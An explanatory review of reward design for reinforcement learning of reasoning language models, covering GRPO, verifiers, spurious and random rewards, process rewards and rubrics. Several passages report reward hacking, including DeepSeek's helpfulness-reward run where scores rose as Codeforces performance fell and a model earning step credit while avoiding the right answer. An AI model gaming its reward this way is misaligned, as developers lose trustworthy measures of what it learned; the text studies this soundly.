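# Reward design and reward-free signals in reinforcement learning for reasoning

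## How a reward trains a reasoning model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving its attempts numerical scores and making the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use it on language models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at mathematics, programming and other work that takes several steps of reasoning. For these models, each attempt is a written answer to a problem.

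When a program scores a model by checking its answer, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces the idea to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. *SmolTulu* (2024) describes the novelty as replacing a learned reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good a response is, with a fixed right-or-wrong score based on the known outcome.

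Researchers disagree about how accurate the score has to be, and most of the evidence comes from small open models working on mathematics. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, went up to 32 billion. Findings from these models may not carry over to the much larger systems that commercial laboratories train.

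### One training step

Most of these experiments use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes like this:

1. The training software draws a batch of problems, or prompts, and freezes a copy of the current model.
2. The frozen copy writes several complete responses to each prompt. Each response is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question; groups of eight or sixteen are common.
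3. A verifier extracts the final answer from each rollout and compares it with the answer key. A match earns 1, anything else 0.
4. The software works out how far each rollout's reward lies above or below its group's average. That figure is the rollout's advantage.
5. An update to the parameters makes the text of above-average rollouts more likely and the text of below-average ones less likely, within limits. The next step starts from the updated model.

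A simple string comparison can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes modern systems that reduce these errors by combining answer extraction, exact matching and symbolic simplification. For programming tasks, the verifier runs tests. *DeepSeekMath* used a learned reward model, which RLVR replaces with a verifier while keeping the rest of the training loop.

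A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so a response is strictly speaking a chain of decisions. But nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, and the reward arrives only at the end. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, therefore liken the problem to a contextual bandit, in which a learner faces one situation, makes one choice (here, the whole response) and receives one reward. Treating the response as a single choice makes credit crude, because every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a response contains a mistake but still reaches the right answer, the mistake gets as much credit as the correct steps.

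### The objective

The model, regarded as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses, is the policy. Policy-gradient methods try to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is a prompt from the set 𝒟, and y is a response that the policy π<sub>θ</sub> produces given x. The reward for that response is r(x, y), and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and responses. So J is the average reward, and training moves θ in small steps in the direction that raises it.

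The verifier is an ordinary program, with no slope to follow. A standard identity gets around this:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The symbol ∇<sub>θ</sub> means "the direction in which to change the parameters so that the following quantity grows fastest". So the recipe is to take each sampled response, find the change that would make it more likely, and weight that change by the response's reward minus a baseline b. Any baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the average direction unchanged, and a good one makes the estimate less noisy. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, gets its baseline from a second network about as large as the model. GRPO uses the average reward of the group, which costs no extra network, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

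$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

A<sub>i</sub> is the advantage of rollout i, r<sub>i</sub> its reward, and G the number of rollouts in the group.

Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. For rewards of 0 and 1 with k correct rollouts, the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G, here √12/8 ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73 and each wrong one (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other splits give other values:

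| Correct of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the top and bottom rows, every rollout's reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is silent with probability p<sup>G</sup> + (1−p)<sup>G</sup>. For a problem the model solves 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight are silent. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups are silent across the 215,608 problems of the Big-Math dataset, based on the problems' recorded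 solve rates. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples more. Rahman and colleagues filter the problems beforehand, sampling sixteen answers to each and keeping only those problems with between one and fifteen correct answers.

Dividing by the standard deviation is contentious. As the table shows, it gives large advantages to rare successes on hard problems and rare failures on easy ones, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, drops the division. Other things equal, a group with one success in eight then moves the model 44% as far as an evenly split group does, compared with 66% with the division.

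### The clipped update

The full GRPO objective adds two restraints:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\}\right]$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})}$$

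The sums run over the G rollouts and over the tokens of each rollout. Rollout y<sub>i</sub> has |y<sub>i</sub>| tokens, y<sub>i,t</sub> is its token at position t, and y<sub>i,&lt;t</sub> is the tokens before it. π<sub>old</sub> is the frozen copy of the model that generated the rollouts. The ratio ρ<sub>i,t</sub> measures how much more likely the token has become since sampling. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 1.1 means the token is 10% more likely.

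The clip function holds that ratio between 1−ε and 1+ε, where ε is a small number the experimenter picks. If ε is 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 at sampling, the objective favors raising that probability only to 0.12 when the rollout's advantage is positive, and lowering it only to 0.08 when the advantage is negative. The min applies the limit only in the intended direction, so if the probability has moved the wrong way, the objective still pushes it back at full strength. The limit is proportional, so a token that started at 0.001 reaches its ceiling at 0.0012. This asymmetry between likely and unlikely tokens becomes important when the rewards are random. Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because the old and new models are identical and every ratio is 1. It matters only on later updates from the same rollouts.

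The last term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the model at the start of training. D<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04, but Chen and colleagues write the objective without the penalty or the division by response length.

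### What the model brings, and how to measure what changes

The model generates every rollout itself, so the solutions that reach the verifier depend on the prior of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning starts), meaning the probabilities it gives to different responses. A method that never appears in a rollout earns no reward, however good it is. If the model would use a certain method once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 rollouts has a 0.6% chance of containing it.

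Policy entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

$$\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)=-\sum_{y}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

A model that splits its probability evenly between two responses has an entropy of 0.69. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy falls to 0.06 and nearly all its rollouts will be the same. Low entropy means the output is confident and repetitive, but not necessarily correct.

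Researchers measure how training changed a model's ability with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time with one sample, it has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 samples and a 96% chance in 64. If training then raises the single-sample rate to 90%, pass@1 rises by 85 points but pass@64 rises by only about 4, because the model could already find the solution given enough samples. *DeepSeekMath* similarly compared pass@k with the accuracy of the majority answer to distinguish more reliable output from greater underlying capability. Pass@k is less informative at large k, because a model that guesses enough times will hit a short numerical answer by luck.

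### From answer keys to coin tosses

The advantage is calculated the same way wherever the zeros and ones come from. If coin tosses set the rewards for eight rollouts and two come up heads, those two rollouts each get an advantage of +1.73, just as two correct ones would. Experimenters have replaced the verifier with many kinds of score, and it helps to order them by how closely they track correctness.

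The most reliable reward is the ground-truth reward, a match with the known answer. Noisy labels rank just below it. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) simulates them by flipping the verifier's verdicts at random, with one probability for correct rollouts and another for incorrect ones. Rahman and colleagues instead corrupt the answer key for a fraction of the prompts. Random flips partly cancel within a group of rollouts, while a wrong key skews the verdicts for the whole group in the same direction.

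*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) groups self-generated rewards under the name reinforcement learning from internal feedback. The software may treat the most common answer in the group as the key, or reward the responses in which the model is most confident. *JURY-RL* (2026) argues that majority voting is easy to scale but not aligned with truth. In the running example, suppose five of the six wrong rollouts agree on the same wrong number. Those five now earn the reward and an advantage of +0.77 each, while the two correct rollouts get −1.29 each. The majority answer is nearly as good as the key on problems the model usually solves, but it is worse than a random reward on problems the model usually fails in the same way.

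A format reward depends only on how a response is presented. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes a version in which a rollout earns the reward by containing the typesetting command that draws a box around a final answer. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) mentions response length as another stand-in for correctness. These signals can correlate with correctness, but only because good answers happen to tend to look a certain way.

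Chen and colleagues define a random reward as 1 or 0 with equal probability, independent of prompt and response. Each rollout's advantage is zero on average, but in a group of eight, the advantages are actually zero only when all eight rewards match, which happens less than 1% of the time. Real verifiers often give every rollout in a group the same reward, so they produce groups with zero advantages more often than random rewards do.

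Deliberately wrong labels are at the bottom of this range. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses two kinds. One inverts the verdict, so in the running example the correct rollouts get −1.73 and the wrong ones get +0.58. The other rewards rollouts that match a majority answer known to be incorrect. An inverted verdict carries as much information about correctness as the true one, with the sign reversed. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "spurious" for any reward with little, no or negative correlation with the right answer, which includes the lower end of this range.

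Researchers describe some of these signals as label-free or reward-free. A reward-free signal carries no outside information about correctness, but it still has to supply a number, because GRPO needs one for every rollout. If every rollout gets zero, the update is zero. Majority votes, the model's confidence and coin tosses are reward-free in this sense, but inverted labels are not, because inverting them requires the answer key. A score from a different model is harder to classify because it uses no answer key but does add some outside information.

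"Reward-free exploration" in reinforcement learning theory is a different idea from improving at a task without a score for it. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020), an agent first collects data from an environment without any reward. It then receives one or more reward functions and must compute a near-optimal policy for each from that data. The problem is to cover the environment well enough for any later goal.

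### Necessary for what?

Claims about whether accurate rewards are necessary can refer to at least three different outcomes. The first is a higher benchmark score, which can occur without better reasoning if the model has learned to put its answer where the checker looks, or if the test problems were in its earlier training data (contamination). The second is greater reliability in an existing ability, so that a model which solves a problem one time in twenty comes to solve it nearly every time. The third is an ability the base model did not have, in which case the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails over any realistic number of samples. A random reward could be enough to raise a score but useless for creating a new ability, and many apparent contradictions in this literature come from confusing these two outcomes.

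In a post on their paper, Shao and colleagues asked what a reward must provide, at a minimum, for training to work. Some researchers hold that an accurate reward is worth the effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a moderate version of this view, in which the reward may be imperfect but must be reliable enough that optimising it improves performance on the real task. Others hold what Interconnects calls the "Elicitation Theory", that this training mostly draws out useful behaviour the base model already has, so a poor signal may sometimes be enough. Some researchers also think a model's own answers contain enough information about correctness to replace the answer key, though *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) acknowledges that when label-free training works "remains unsettled".

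## The case for careful reward design

The argument for spending effort on the reward goes roughly like this:

1. The reward is the only channel through which the update learns which answers are right.
2. Optimization finds any difference between the reward and the designer's goal.
3. That difference costs more as developers scale training up.

If all of these claims are true, the quality of the reward decides what a model learns. But some are mathematical results, some are measurements, and some are still mostly predictions.

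In the GRPO update formula, the advantage is the only term that depends on whether an answer is right, so no other term can correct a checker's mistake. Suppose the answer key reads "1/2" and the checker only compares strings. Out of eight rollouts, one ends in "1/2", one in "0.5" and six in wrong numbers. The rollout ending in "1/2" gets an advantage of +2.65, but the one ending in "0.5" gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones.

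The claim holds only for the update, however, because developers can also use supervised examples to show a model what right answers look like. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning models, including a supervised stage with about 600,000 reasoning samples. The team collected these by sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones. Selecting them also required a way to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, so using supervised examples doesn't do much to reduce the importance of checking.

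Researchers have many times observed reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed reward by earning it in a way its designers did not intend. When Guo and colleagues trained a model against a learned model of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, fell. However, optimization does not exploit every flaw. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that a model can only exploit a flaw if some of its rollouts trigger it.

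The scaling premise rests mostly on argument. The closest evidence comes from training runs that went too far. Guo and colleagues used learned preference rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because they found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. Their run with rule-based rewards lasted 10,400 steps. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) weakened the penalty for moving away from the reference model and found that models that moved further usually had lower average benchmark scores. Their reward came from rule-based checks, so the problem was presumably what the reward left out. A reward for arithmetic, for example, doesn't measure the other skills a developer wants to keep. A direct test of the premise would have to vary the accuracy of the reward and the amount of training together, and neither experiment did.

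The rest of the scaling case is an extrapolation. In his Interconnects post on random rewards, Lambert guessed (his word) that post-training took 1–3% of the total computation for OpenAI's o1 and 10–30% for its successor, o3. When reinforcement learning is a short finishing stage, a bad reward has little time to do harm, and little new behaviour depends on a good one. Both could change with ten times the computation. The post quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, who points to the systems that learned Go and chess beyond human level from reward alone, "provided the RL signal is sufficiently clean". The analogy is fair, but Go and chess have rules that settle who won, and most of the work in reward design goes into finding a similarly clear test of success for tasks without such rules.

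### Why Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 used rules

Lambert and colleagues introduced the term RLVR. Their verifier was a simple function:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They set α to 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further. The original version of RLVR trained on more than mathematics. Half of its roughly 30,000 prompts came from GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and MATH (competition problems), where the function compares an extracted answer with the key. The other half were instructions with checkable constraints, such as a word limit, and each type of constraint had its own checking function.

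Lambert and colleagues tried adding a learned reward model's score to the rule-based reward on GSM8K, but the rule-based reward did better alone. The learned scores seemed to add noise, especially in the average over all their benchmarks. The learned model was still useful for Proximal Policy Optimization, where training went best when the baseline network started as a copy of it. An imprecise reward model may be good enough for a baseline even if it is a poor target for optimization.

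DeepSeek made the same choice at a much larger scale. R1-Zero, the company's experiment in pure reinforcement learning, started from a base model with 671 billion parameters. Its reward was the sum of two rule-based terms with equal weight:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + r_{\text{format}}$$

Guo and colleagues avoided neural reward models on reasoning tasks, including models that score individual steps, because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. They added that retraining the reward model would take a lot of computation and complicate the pipeline.

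R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This shows that rule-based rewards can be enough to produce a gain this large in a very large model. A learned reward might also have worked on the same problems, but the paper reports no such run for comparison.

The use of rule-based rewards also determined which problems R1 could be trained on. The mathematics set had 26,000 problems whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. Guo and colleagues left out proofs because they are difficult to verify. All 22,000 science questions were multiple choice.

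DeepSeek trained reward models for helpfulness and safety, which fixed rules could not score. To label 66,000 pairs of responses for helpfulness, they had another DeepSeek model judge each pair four times, with the order of the two responses randomized, and discarded pairs with nearly equal scores. They also kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, so that the reward model would not learn to score answers higher for being long. Despite these precautions, the reward hacking on Codeforces happened with this helpfulness model.

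### Checking answers and programs

A mathematics checker can find the final answer more easily if designers tell the model where to put it, so R1-Zero had to present its answers in a specified format, such as inside a box. Gupta and Joshi report that the choice of extraction method can shift scores on MATH by as much as 10 points.

Checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cover, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but on average the checkers accepted only 86–93% of correct answers. On general science questions, where answers are often phrases, they accepted only 35–58% of correct answers. Settings can matter as much as the choice of software. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equal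 to the key. The audit also found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the correct number is 10,000 or larger, an error that a designer would miss without testing large numbers.

The more familiar problem with tests for programs is that they can accept wrong answers. If every list used to test a sorting program contains distinct numbers, a program that deletes duplicates will pass. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests of HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark, 80-fold, models' measured pass@k fell by as much as 19.3–28.9%.

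DeepSeek's procedure for building tests shows the work involved. Guo and colleagues had collected 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public. They had an older model write programs that generate test inputs, including inputs large enough to make slow solutions run out of time. They discarded any test that known correct submissions failed, then selected from the rest the tests that caught known incorrect submissions. This method needs both correct and incorrect human solutions, which competition sites have and most workplaces do not. Without that filtering, tests written by models can be unreliable. In one audit of software-repair tasks, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

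### Format and length

Few designers reward correctness alone. R1-Zero's format term required the model to put its reasoning between designated tags, so that people could find and study it. This was probably harmless, but GRPO can give format as much weight as correctness. Suppose each term is worth 0 or 1 and all eight rollouts get a hard problem wrong. With an accuracy reward alone, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a format term is added and four of the eight use the tags properly, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, the same as in a group that splits evenly between right and wrong answers. On problems the model can't solve, it therefore learns only from the format term, until every rollout follows the format.

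Other reward terms express preferences unrelated to correctness. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for R1 Guo and colleagues added a language-consistency reward, the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language. They tested this term separately on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that it kept the language stable and mathematics scores about the same, but made coding scores slightly worse. They kept it because it made the output easier for people to read.

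Response length causes a different problem. In a toy experiment by Clay and colleagues, a model earned its reward by producing a certain film quotation anywhere in its response. They had to add a length penalty because the model could otherwise keep generating text until the quotation appeared. Real training runs also limit response length, so designers have to decide how to treat responses that reach the limit. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of −10 to any unfinished response, which discourages endless output but penalizes a correct solution that needed more room as much as a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi report that such penalties act as noise in the reward. Some designers instead leave unfinished responses out of the update, which helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

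### Scoring the steps

A reward for the final answer has nothing to offer on a problem the model never solves, and it treats a lucky guess like a sound derivation. Process rewards address both problems by scoring intermediate steps. A simple version is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\,s_j(x,y)$$

where s<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the response gets step j right and 0 if it doesn't, and w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of that step. Take a problem with five steps whose weights double each time: 1/31, 2/31, 4/31, 8/31 and 16/31. A rollout that gets through two steps before going wrong earns 0.10, and one that gets through four earns 0.48. An answer-only reward gives both of them zero.

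Clay and colleagues compared rewarding only the final answer with rewarding intermediate steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a problem from AIME 2025 that asks for the number of integer solutions to an equation. For the step-based reward, a second language model gave partial credit for five intermediate results, with credit rising steeply towards the end. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on the final answer alone, and 92.2% after training on the steps.

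That is a huge difference, but it comes from one problem and a judge built around its solution. Someone had to know which five intermediate results mattered, and that is much more information than an answer key contains. The result tells us what an excellent process reward can do, and leaves open whether anyone can produce one for thousands of problems. (Whether the model gained a new ability here or just became able to reach an old one is a separate argument.)

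A model can also learn to collect partial credit without solving the problem. Clay and colleagues trained another copy of the model to avoid the correct solution. Under the step-based reward, this copy's average reward climbed to about 0.6, but it never got the right answer in their evaluation. The problem was milder in the film-quotation experiment, where partial credit depended on edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the target. A small model that produced the quotation about 0.5% of the time reached nearly 50% with this reward, compared with 10% when only the full quotation counted. But for a model that already produced the quotation fairly often, partial credit gave worse results than the strict reward, probably because a near miss received almost as much reward as the full quotation. Partial credit therefore seems to help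 most while successes are rare.

General-purpose process reward models, which score the steps of any problem, learn from labelled examples rather than a purpose-built list of milestones. According to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection of step-by-step judgements, are wrong. They also describe an experiment in which a model trained against a process reward model lost 43% of its reward gain once the researchers rephrased its responses. Evidently, much of what it had learned was a writing style that the reward model scored highly. VeriGate, a 2026 design, limits exposure to these problems by using the process model only when every rollout in a group has failed, since an answer-only reward provides no learning signal in that case.

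### Rubrics for tasks without a single answer

There is no answer key for medical advice or an essay. Designers can write a rubric instead, a list of criteria for each prompt, and have a language model judge whether a response meets them. A common way to combine the verdicts is a weighted average:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here c<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge decides the response meets criterion k, and w<sub>k</sub> is that criterion's weight. For example, suppose a prompt describes chest pain, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking about current medicines and 2 for plain language. A clear response that recommends urgent care but doesn't ask about medicines scores 0.7.

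The person or model that writes a rubric can get it wrong, which measurably worsens the trained model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics written with and without a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report that on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the model trained with reference-based rubrics scored 35.9 and the other scored 32.0. This comparison covers only two kinds of rubric, so it doesn't show whether rubrics beat other rewards. On that question, the survey cites a study in which a checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test of such models, yet trained better policies. Apparently, a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't establish how well it works as a training reward.

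A better judge does not fix a bad rubric. The clearest example in the survey is a training run that Gupta and Joshi describe, in which a strong judge applied its rubric reliably throughout. Other judges, who compared the responses without seeing the rubric, still preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% of prompts. The model had presumably improved on the rubric's criteria but got worse at things nobody had thought to include.

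### Trained verifiers

When a rule keeps rejecting correct answers, designers can train a model to catch them. A cheap arrangement is to consult that model only after the rule has said no:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the rule accepts } y\\ V_\phi(x,y,y^*) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

V<sub>φ</sub> is the trained verifier, which compares the response with the reference answer y* and returns 1 or 0. In the earlier example, the rule would reject "0.5", but the verifier would recognize it as 1/2 and the rollout would get its reward. TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, works this way. Gupta and Joshi report a final score of 54.46 when the verifier corrects the rule's wrongful rejections and 51.82 with the rule alone, while each training step takes about 6% longer. Nobody has published how often TinyV accepts wrong answers, the error that worried DeepSeek. A more elaborate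 verifier, xVerify, classified answers far more accurately than a rule-based checker, but using it as a reward added only 0.8 points. At least for mathematics with short answers, most of the benefit of verification seems to come from the rule.

Proofs are harder, because there is no short answer for a rule to compare. One solution is to collect proofs that experts have graded, train a verifier to predict the grade g, for instance by minimizing

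$$\big(V_\phi(x,y)-g\big)^2,$$

and then use its predictions as rewards for a second model that writes proofs. If experts give half marks to a proof with a repairable hole, the verifier should learn to do so too, and the proof writer gets credit that an all-or-nothing check would withhold. DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, uses a trained verifier for proofs. It is a notable turn for DeepSeek, which had left proofs out of R1's training and kept neural reward models away from reasoning.

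The alternative is to have the model write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, whose software checks every inference. This removes the learned judge from only part of the problem. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean the same thing as the original question. One system that translated answers into Lean and then tried to prove them had a precision of 84.5%, so roughly one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. A rule-based check of a numerical answer is much more precise.

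### When there is no checker

The main objection to careful reward design is the time and effort it takes. Many tasks have no answer keys, tests or rubrics because nobody has written them. Even a good checker can be too slow. Guo and colleagues did not apply large-scale reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and they report that R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's previous model. They also concede that a dependable reward is difficult to build for tasks such as writing, so for those they used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

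Designers have a few answers. One is that checking is often cheaper than it looks once someone sets out to do it. In an audit of training tasks for coding models, an automated procedure repaired 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for a total of $3.60. Another is to drop the checker and keep the reference answer. VeriFree, for example, lets the model write out its reasoning and then rewards it with the probability it gives to the reference answer:

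$$r=\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x,z)$$

where z is the reasoning. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of 0.6 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the first earns six times as much, and no program has to decide whether two phrasings are equivalent. When there is exactly one correct way to write the answer, this is the same on average as an exact-match reward. RLPR, a related method, uses the average probability of the answer's tokens. On general questions, its score ranked a correct response above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule and 69% for a model-based verifier. Both methods still need a reference answer for every question, so they remove only half of the cost.

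In 2026, most open reasoning models are still trained mainly with rule-based rewards, according to Gupta and Joshi. Researchers have been supplementing these rewards with small verifiers that review answers the rules reject, audits that look for weak tests before training, and rubrics for subjects without an answer key. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because accuracy on a fixed test set can be misleading once the model has changed.

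The designers' answers are only partly convincing, because many of their substitutes for a rule still rely on a language model as the judge. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, one study found that a language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule accepted none. Such leniency makes it hard to be confident in these judges on tasks where we can't check them. There is also the least evidence for the tasks where accurate rewards would be most valuable, such as long jobs in which a model uses software tools. Researchers have audited the graders for such tasks, but Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested how those graders' errors affect a model trained with them.

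## The case that rewards mainly bring out existing abilities

People who hold the elicitation view think reinforcement learning mostly increases how often a model uses good methods it already knows. They doubt that the model improves mainly by finding out which answers are right, as the work on checkers assumes. A base model has already read an enormous amount of mathematics and picked up several ways of tackling a problem, some much better than others, but it doesn't use the good ones consistently. On this view, a poor reward can sometimes correct this nearly as well as an accurate one.

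Shao and colleagues' experiments in *Spurious Rewards*, first published in May 2025, made prominent the view that rewards mainly bring out existing abilities. In slides on the paper, they state the hypothesis as "eliciting existing behaviors that have already been learned during pre-training". They restrict it to "current academic scales", which are far smaller than commercial laboratories' training runs.

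### Changing only the reward

Shao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained it with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public set of mathematics problems with known answers. At each step, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 64 problems, and they updated it eight times using the resulting 1,024 rollouts. They left out the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They repeated the training with different rules for assigning rewards of zero or one.

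The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500. After 300 steps, Shao and colleagues report these gains:

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Gain (points) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | its answer matches the answer key | +29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority vote | its answer matches the most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | +27.1 | 76.5% |
| One example | its answer matches the key, with a single problem as the whole training set | +26.0 | 75.4% |
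| Incorrect labels | its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer, using only problems where that answer is wrong | +24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | it contains at least one non-empty answer box | +13.8 | 63.2% |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. They even beat the format reward, which has at least some connection with finishing a solution. Most of the rewards raised the score within 50 steps, though the random one took longer. The probability of a random reward had little effect on the eventual gain, as long as it was above zero. When each rollout had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward, only about one group in 64 contained any reward, so a typical step had one group to learn from, but the model still eventually improved by a similar amount. When the chance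 was zero, training had no effect, as the formula predicts.

Rewarding incorrect labels can still provide a useful training signal. The labels are wrong answers that the model tends to reach, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many are close to the right answer, so the reasoning that leads to them may be largely sound. A rollout must also end in an answer the checker can extract before it can match a label, so the reward partly works as a format reward. Selecting the problems where the majority answer was wrong also required the answer key. Of the six rewards, only the coin toss is independent of the response.

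### Newer problems and other models

The gains shrink on harder and newer problems. On AIME 2024, the answer key added 15.3 points, the format reward 10.3, and the incorrect and random rewards 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, which took place after every model in the study was released, the answer key had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each competition has only 30 questions, so Shao and colleagues warn against reading much into differences of less than about two points. They speculate that the 2025 questions are less similar to the model's earlier training data, which leaves less for a spurious reward to bring out.

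Other model families responded very differently. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, started at 9.0% on MATH-500 and gained 15.5 points with the answer key. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and gained 7.4 and 7.2 points from the two most informative signals. No other signal added more than 0.4 points to either model, and several lowered the scores. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models fell in between, gaining clearly from every signal except random rewards.

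This pattern fits the elicitation view fairly well, though it is a problem for anyone who hopes to do without answer keys. If a spurious reward can only bring out what a model already has, its effect should depend on the model. Shao and colleagues conjecture that models from the same family react alike because they learned from similar text. They also found that smaller models benefited less from spurious rewards. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math, for instance, needed more than 100 steps to improve with random rewards. They suggest that larger models benefit more because they have retained more from pretraining.

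### Code that nobody runs

To support this explanation, Shao and colleagues identified a behavior in Qwen2.5-Math that Llama and OLMo lack, which they call code reasoning. The model writes a short Python program in the middle of its answer, writes what the program would print, and continues from there. It cannot run the program, so it has to predict the output as it would any other text. One MATH-500 question asks for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3). The model wrote a program to compute it, followed by the "output" 10.816653826391969, which is √117 to more than a dozen decimal places. It then gave the correct answer, 3√13.

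Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers that reasoned only in words. With most of the rewards, the share of answers with code reached about 90% within 15 training steps. With random rewards, that share rose more slowly, eventually reaching 95.6%.

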